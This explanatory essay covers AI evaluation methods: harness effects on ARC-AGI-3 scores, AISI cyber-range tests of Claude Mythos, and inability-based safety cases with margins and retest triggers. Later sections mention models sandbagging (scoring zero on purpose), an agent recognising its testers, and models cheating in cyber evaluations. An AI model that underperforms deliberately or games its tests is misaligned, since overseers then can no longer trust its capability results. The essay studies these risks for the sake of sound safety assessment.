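Researchers at Duke University built a harness that lets a model run Python code to search its own past moves. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the launch models, scored 0.0% on a variant of the game tr87 without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. Better access to its past moves, together with the ability to run code, therefore removed the zero on tr87 but not the one on bp35.

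Systems without a language model had also outscored the launch models by keeping track of what their actions did. In a summer 2025 preview contest, a small neural network won with 12.58% by learning which actions changed the picture. The runner-up scored 6.71% by building a map of the positions it had seen. Those scores came from three hidden games, so they are only loosely comparable with the launch scores.

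### Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games both with its Standard harness and with its Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. The table shows the results at each reasoning level.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
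| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored almost the same at every reasoning effort setting, and the small differences may be chance because ARC Prize does not average over repeated runs. In the Standard harness, its score at low effort was less than a third of its score at maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting.

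Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. One plausible explanation is that without private reasoning, a model does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking may move to the private reasoning, which the harness discards.

Astra was also good at writing notes. ARC Prize found that it recorded objects, rules and plans in its own compact shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had also translated games into algebraic notation. Part of the rise in Standard scores may therefore come from better note-taking, which is a real ability but only one part of learning an unfamiliar game.

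### Dividing the credit

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. Separating the effect of the model from that of the settings requires four scores, one of which must be estimated.

| Model at maximum effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and history compacted |
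|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 22% (estimated above) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The lowest and highest scores differ by about 91 points. Replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness adds 55 points, and changing the harness then adds 36. If the harness is changed first, Sol gains about 15 points, and replacing it with Astra adds the remaining 76. The new model thus accounts for between 60% and 84% of the gain at maximum effort. The harness change matters much more at low effort, where it adds 80 points to Astra's score.

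Neither change alone would have been enough. Sol still failed most of the test with its reasoning preserved, and Astra lost more than a third of the marks when its reasoning was not preserved.

The rise was also steep because partial understanding became rare. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even on games it could solve. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Such a model tends to get either very little or nearly full marks for a game, so its total score can rise quickly as it understands more games.

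### The dispute over the harness

ARC Prize wants to test every company's models with the same minimal harness, so that differences in score come from the models. It also argues that a harness can contain its designers' understanding of the games. To demonstrate this, it released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. In its view, a truly general AI should be able to decide what to write down without outside help designed for the task.

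ARC Prize's evidence against specially built harnesses is less convincing. It says their success on games the designers had seen does not carry over to new ones, and the result on bp35 supports this. But tr87 was also new to the Duke researchers, who had built their harness around three other games, and Opus 4.6's score on it rose from zero to 97.1% with the harness.

OpenAI argues that a test should run a model the way its developer trained it and its customers use it. OpenAI trains its models with their past reasoning available, and ChatGPT keeps that reasoning available too. The two settings give the model no information about the games, and any customer can use them.

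OpenAI has an interest in this argument. The experiment raised its own model's score just after a competitor had taken the record, and the post recommends that developers move to the interface OpenAI sells. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then used the higher score to announce that the new model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". But OpenAI is not the only source for the effect, since ARC Prize also found a large effect in its own tests of Astra on hidden games.

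François Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder, he considers general-purpose settings fair if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to all users of the interface, but he considers a harness built for the test unfair. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

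The comparison with people is another reason to preserve a model's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize treats Astra's results with code-writing tools separately because its human testers had no such tools. But those testers could remember what they were thinking one move earlier, while a model in the Standard harness can do so only if it wrote the thought down.

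## Cyber-attack simulations: zeros as evidence of safety

A misleading zero on ARC-AGI-3 leads to a bad forecast, but one on a test of hacking ability can do more damage, because a developer or government may take it as a reason to release the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models by having them attack simulated computer systems. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had failed one of these simulations, and in May that a newer version of the model had completed it.

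### The expert-level tasks

AISI's simpler tests are *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which a model has to find and use a weakness in a target system to reach a hidden string of characters. They have four levels of difficulty, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A year later, Mythos Preview completed expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

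Part of that rise could come from longer attempts. Mythos had up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and AISI doesn't give the limit for the models that failed before April 2025. But the effect is probably small. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Mythos solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. AISI estimates each of these tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours.

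A token limit that suits older models can be too low for newer ones, as Verma's maths tests suggested. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) explains that extra tokens used to make little difference because many models lost track of what they had done and struggled to recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, new models have made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number.

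### Cooling Tower

Real attacks take many steps across many machines, so AISI also built two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

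The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos did not complete it in April, but AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the range's IT sections. Its performance on the ranges was also still improving when attempts ended at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains with a higher limit.

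In May, AISI reported results for a newer *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved later in its development. It completed Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

These results do not quite prove that the newer checkpoint was better. AISI doesn't say how many attempts it made at Cooling Tower in April. If it made ten, and the two checkpoints were equally capable, there would be about an 11% chance of all three successes going to the newer one. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could also be luck. But both results point the same way, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the later version as much stronger.

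### What the April zero supported

A careful reader in April could have concluded that one version of Mythos, in AISI's harness and with 100 million tokens, did not complete one simulated attack. Its performance in other conditions was harder to judge, because some features of the test made success easier and others made it harder. The ranges had no human defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. A model that fails in those conditions would presumably do no better against the same system with defences. But the token limit may have stopped the model too early.

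AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would therefore have recorded a zero for every model, including one that could finish the attack more often than not. Real attackers can choose their own limit. In AISI's capture-the-flag tests, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Mythos costs more, but a well-funded attacker could still afford to go far beyond AISI's budget.

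The zero was almost no evidence of how well the model could attack industrial systems. The steps of a range come in sequence, so a model that gets stuck on an early one never reaches the later ones. To test the industrial steps separately, AISI would have to start the model beyond the IT sections.

There was also little reason to expect a long series of further failures. The obstacle was ordinary IT, where models were improving quickly. Mythos got six steps further through The Last Ones than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. As in the earlier ten-step example, a modest improvement could be enough to end the zeros. If Cooling Tower's seven steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from 70% to 84% would raise the share of completed attempts from about 8% to 30%. The real steps are surely not equally hard, but these facts together made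 it reasonable to expect one of the next few models to succeed. Success came about a month later, without Anthropic releasing a new model.

### The inability argument

An *inability argument* holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a model is safe is implicitly making this argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument in full for cyber-attacks. It does so as a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, which is also used in the nuclear and aviation industries. The paper offers the template as a proof of concept and acknowledges that following it would not guarantee safety.

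The argument begins with the claim that releasing a given model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues divide the risk into conventional attacks and new kinds of attack. Because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, their template relies on other measures for the new kinds: monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

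For conventional attacks, the developer lists ways the model could contribute to harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For example, someone with technical skills but no security training might use the model to match a cybersecurity apprentice's ability to find weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to test at least the easiest of these scenarios, on the grounds that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

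Developers don't want to test a model on real infrastructure, so they choose stand-in tasks that require similar skills, such as capture-the-flag tasks. They also need a score threshold, ideally based on experiments that show how well people at each skill level do without the model. Testers then run the model, alone or with people using it, to see whether the scores stay below the threshold. They also have to show that the scores reflect the best the model can do. At the most demanding standard, they keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until further work barely raises the scores.

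Each step rests on an assumption that could be wrong. The table lists the main assumptions and the objections to them that Goemans and colleagues raise or that follow from their account.

| Part of the argument | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest attacks | A model that can't help with these can't help with harder ones | Models find some things easy that people find hard |
| Stand-in tasks | A dangerous model would pass them | Evaluators pick tasks that the model does badly on |
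| Pass mark | It matches the ability of real attackers | Volunteers in an experiment lack an attacker's motivation |
| Elicitation | Testers get as much out of the model as attackers will | A government has better training data than the testers |
| Effort | The model is trying | It underperforms on purpose |
| Monitoring | The developer will notice new threats and act in time | Harm comes too quickly, or the developer is reluctant to withdraw a product |

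Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities instead. This would make a long argument look less secure. If all six assumptions in the table were independent and 90% likely, the chance that all of them held would be only 53%. A model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is bad, so this wouldn't mean the model was 47% likely to be dangerous. But the developer would have much less evidence of its safety than a row of zero scores suggests.

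### Which zeros are reassuring

The assumption about the easiest attacks looks particularly doubtful. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. In April, Mythos completed a 32-step attack on one range but got stuck on a seven-step attack on the other, Cooling Tower. The number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty, but testers would have been wrong to infer from that failure that the model couldn't manage a longer attack.

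A zero supports a claim of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have passed the test. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a harmless model would always score zero. A zero on an easy test, which a dangerous model would fail only 5% of the time, lowers that chance to about 1%. A zero on a hard test, which a dangerous model would fail 80% of the time, lowers it only to about 17%.

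Tests on which successive models keep scoring zero are usually hard, so the zeros are not very reassuring. While Mythos was still failing Cooling Tower, for example, AISI had already concluded from The Last Ones that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access. A developer who wants to show inability needs the model to fail much easier tests, and such failures become harder to find as models improve.

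Models could also score zero on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of it, but by December 2025 the possibility seemed serious enough for AISI to publish a trial of ten detection methods. To hide an ability from testers, a model would first have to recognise that it was being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. This shows that an agent can recognise its testers, but not that it would fail on purpose. The template's main check is to train the model on correct solutions, which should bring out a hidden ability, though the training can fail if the solutions don't suit the model. Sandbagging is an unlikely explanation for the Cooling Tower zero, since Mythos completed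 an entire attack on The Last Ones in the same round of tests. Successes need checking too, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

### Criticism of developers' reports

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examines reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its main criticism is that the companies usually give scores and a conclusion about safety without explaining how the scores support the conclusion or what result would change their minds.

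OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. OpenAI said its models did not do well enough on these tasks to be dangerous, but it did not say what score would have been too high. Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 did "generally better" than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three ranges, two of which Sonnet had already passed. Stein-Perlman considered Google DeepMind's scores low enough to suggest safety, but the company did not state its pass marks either.

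He also found signs that companies were not getting their models' best performance. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic's score for Sonnet 3.7 was 0.24, although the evaluation non-profit METR had earlier got 0.51 with its predecessor, Sonnet 3.6. Google DeepMind's score on its one test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman also cites Meta's CyberSecEval 2, the test on which Project Naptime's harness had greatly raised a model's score. He adds that the model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its tests had not shown it.

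In reply to the post, one reader defended the high pass marks, arguing that tests exaggerate how useful a model is in practice because they don't require long-term memory or learning on the job. This reader still criticised Anthropic for not explaining its reasoning. Another asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation.

High pass marks are partly justified, because a model that solves short exercises may not be able to sustain a real attack. But that is a reason to run longer tests, and when AISI did so, Mythos completed an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nor does it justify leaving pass marks unexplained, since a developer who thinks a score of 70% is harmless can explain why and say what score would not be harmless.

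Anthropic did describe consistent success on one set of its capture-the-flag tasks as probably a minimum requirement for giving meaningful help with cyber operations. Critics can check that specific claim, and if it is right, a zero on those tasks would be good evidence of safety.

### Which version of the model failed

An inability argument applies only to the model tested. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored zero on Cooling Tower, but that name covered more than one checkpoint. Epoch AI explains that some early tests used an internal checkpoint. Participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using the model in cyber-defence, received the stronger April version. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* also reports that partners had the newer checkpoint. The zero therefore probably never applied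 to the version that outside organisations were using.

AISI concluded that capabilities can increase sharply without a new release. A developer who changes a model after testing it has to test it again or show that the change could not have affected the result.

An inability claim can go out of date even if nobody changes the model, because users may find better prompts, build a better harness or pay for longer attempts. The risk is greater for an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes the numbers that make it work. Anyone can copy such a model and train it further, and the developer can't take it back. Goemans and colleagues therefore say that a safety case for an open-weight model needs more foresight.

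The tests in a safety case also can't show that the next model will fail. Newer models usually do better, but AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set, so one model's success doesn't guarantee that the next will succeed.

### Margins, expiry dates and retests

A *safety margin* is the gap between the score a developer accepts and the score that would be dangerous. Goemans and colleagues recommend pass marks low enough that some improvement after release would not make the model dangerous. Anthropic once planned a simple version. It would have counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because it expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be made much more reliable.

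The margin has to cover whatever improvements attackers might make, which can be large. AISI measures models by their *time horizon*, the length of the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, the best models had a horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. A developer who tested with 2.5 million tokens would need a sevenfold margin just to allow for the larger token budget, before accounting for better tools or training.

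Testing at several limits would show how much margin is needed. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, it is only a lower bound. A score that has levelled off is better evidence of a ceiling. But McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the test itself can cause the levelling-off, for instance by managing the model's memory poorly or giving it few chances to revise an answer. They also point out that high limits show what a well-funded group could do, while low limits show what almost anyone could do.

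A zero doesn't show how close a model came to succeeding, so testers need a finer measure, such as the number of steps completed. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, so testers could track the remaining gap before any model had finished.

An *expiry date* limits how long people may rely on a result without new evidence. Suppose that the best models can reliably do one-hour tasks, and that the danger begins when they can do eight-hour tasks, three doublings later. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this time horizon doubled every eight months, which would put the danger two years away. Its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months would shorten that to 14 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. If attackers could also extend the horizon from one hour to seven by using more tokens, models would reach eight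 hours in less than a month on the 4.7-month trend.

AISI says its trend line is not a prediction, and its estimates for long tasks depend on just six examples. A date calculated this way is therefore very uncertain, and a cautious developer would choose an early one. The calculation also applies to new models. For an unchanged model, the date depends on how quickly attackers' tools improve and how quickly the cost of running the model falls.

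A *retest trigger* is an event after which an old result no longer counts and the test must be repeated. The template's revision procedure works this way when the threats change. Other sensible triggers would be a new checkpoint, a better harness, a large fall in price or a first success by a comparable model. For Cooling Tower, a three-month expiry date would have been too late, because AISI reported the first success after about one month, but testing every new checkpoint would have caught the change.

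### When a model has no margin left

AISI recommends placing less confidence in an inability argument as scores approach the dangerous level, because small errors in the tests or the pass mark then matter more. Past some point, a developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent harm even though the model is capable of it. Around the start of 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted researcher Buck Shlegeris's prediction that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

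He was roughly right about some risks. In May 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous capabilities related to biological weapons. In April 2026, it decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, citing the model's large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive work.

Restricting access also protects people for only a limited time. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones. That is one more than Opus 4.6 averaged in AISI's April results.

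Developers still use inability arguments for other dangers. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.
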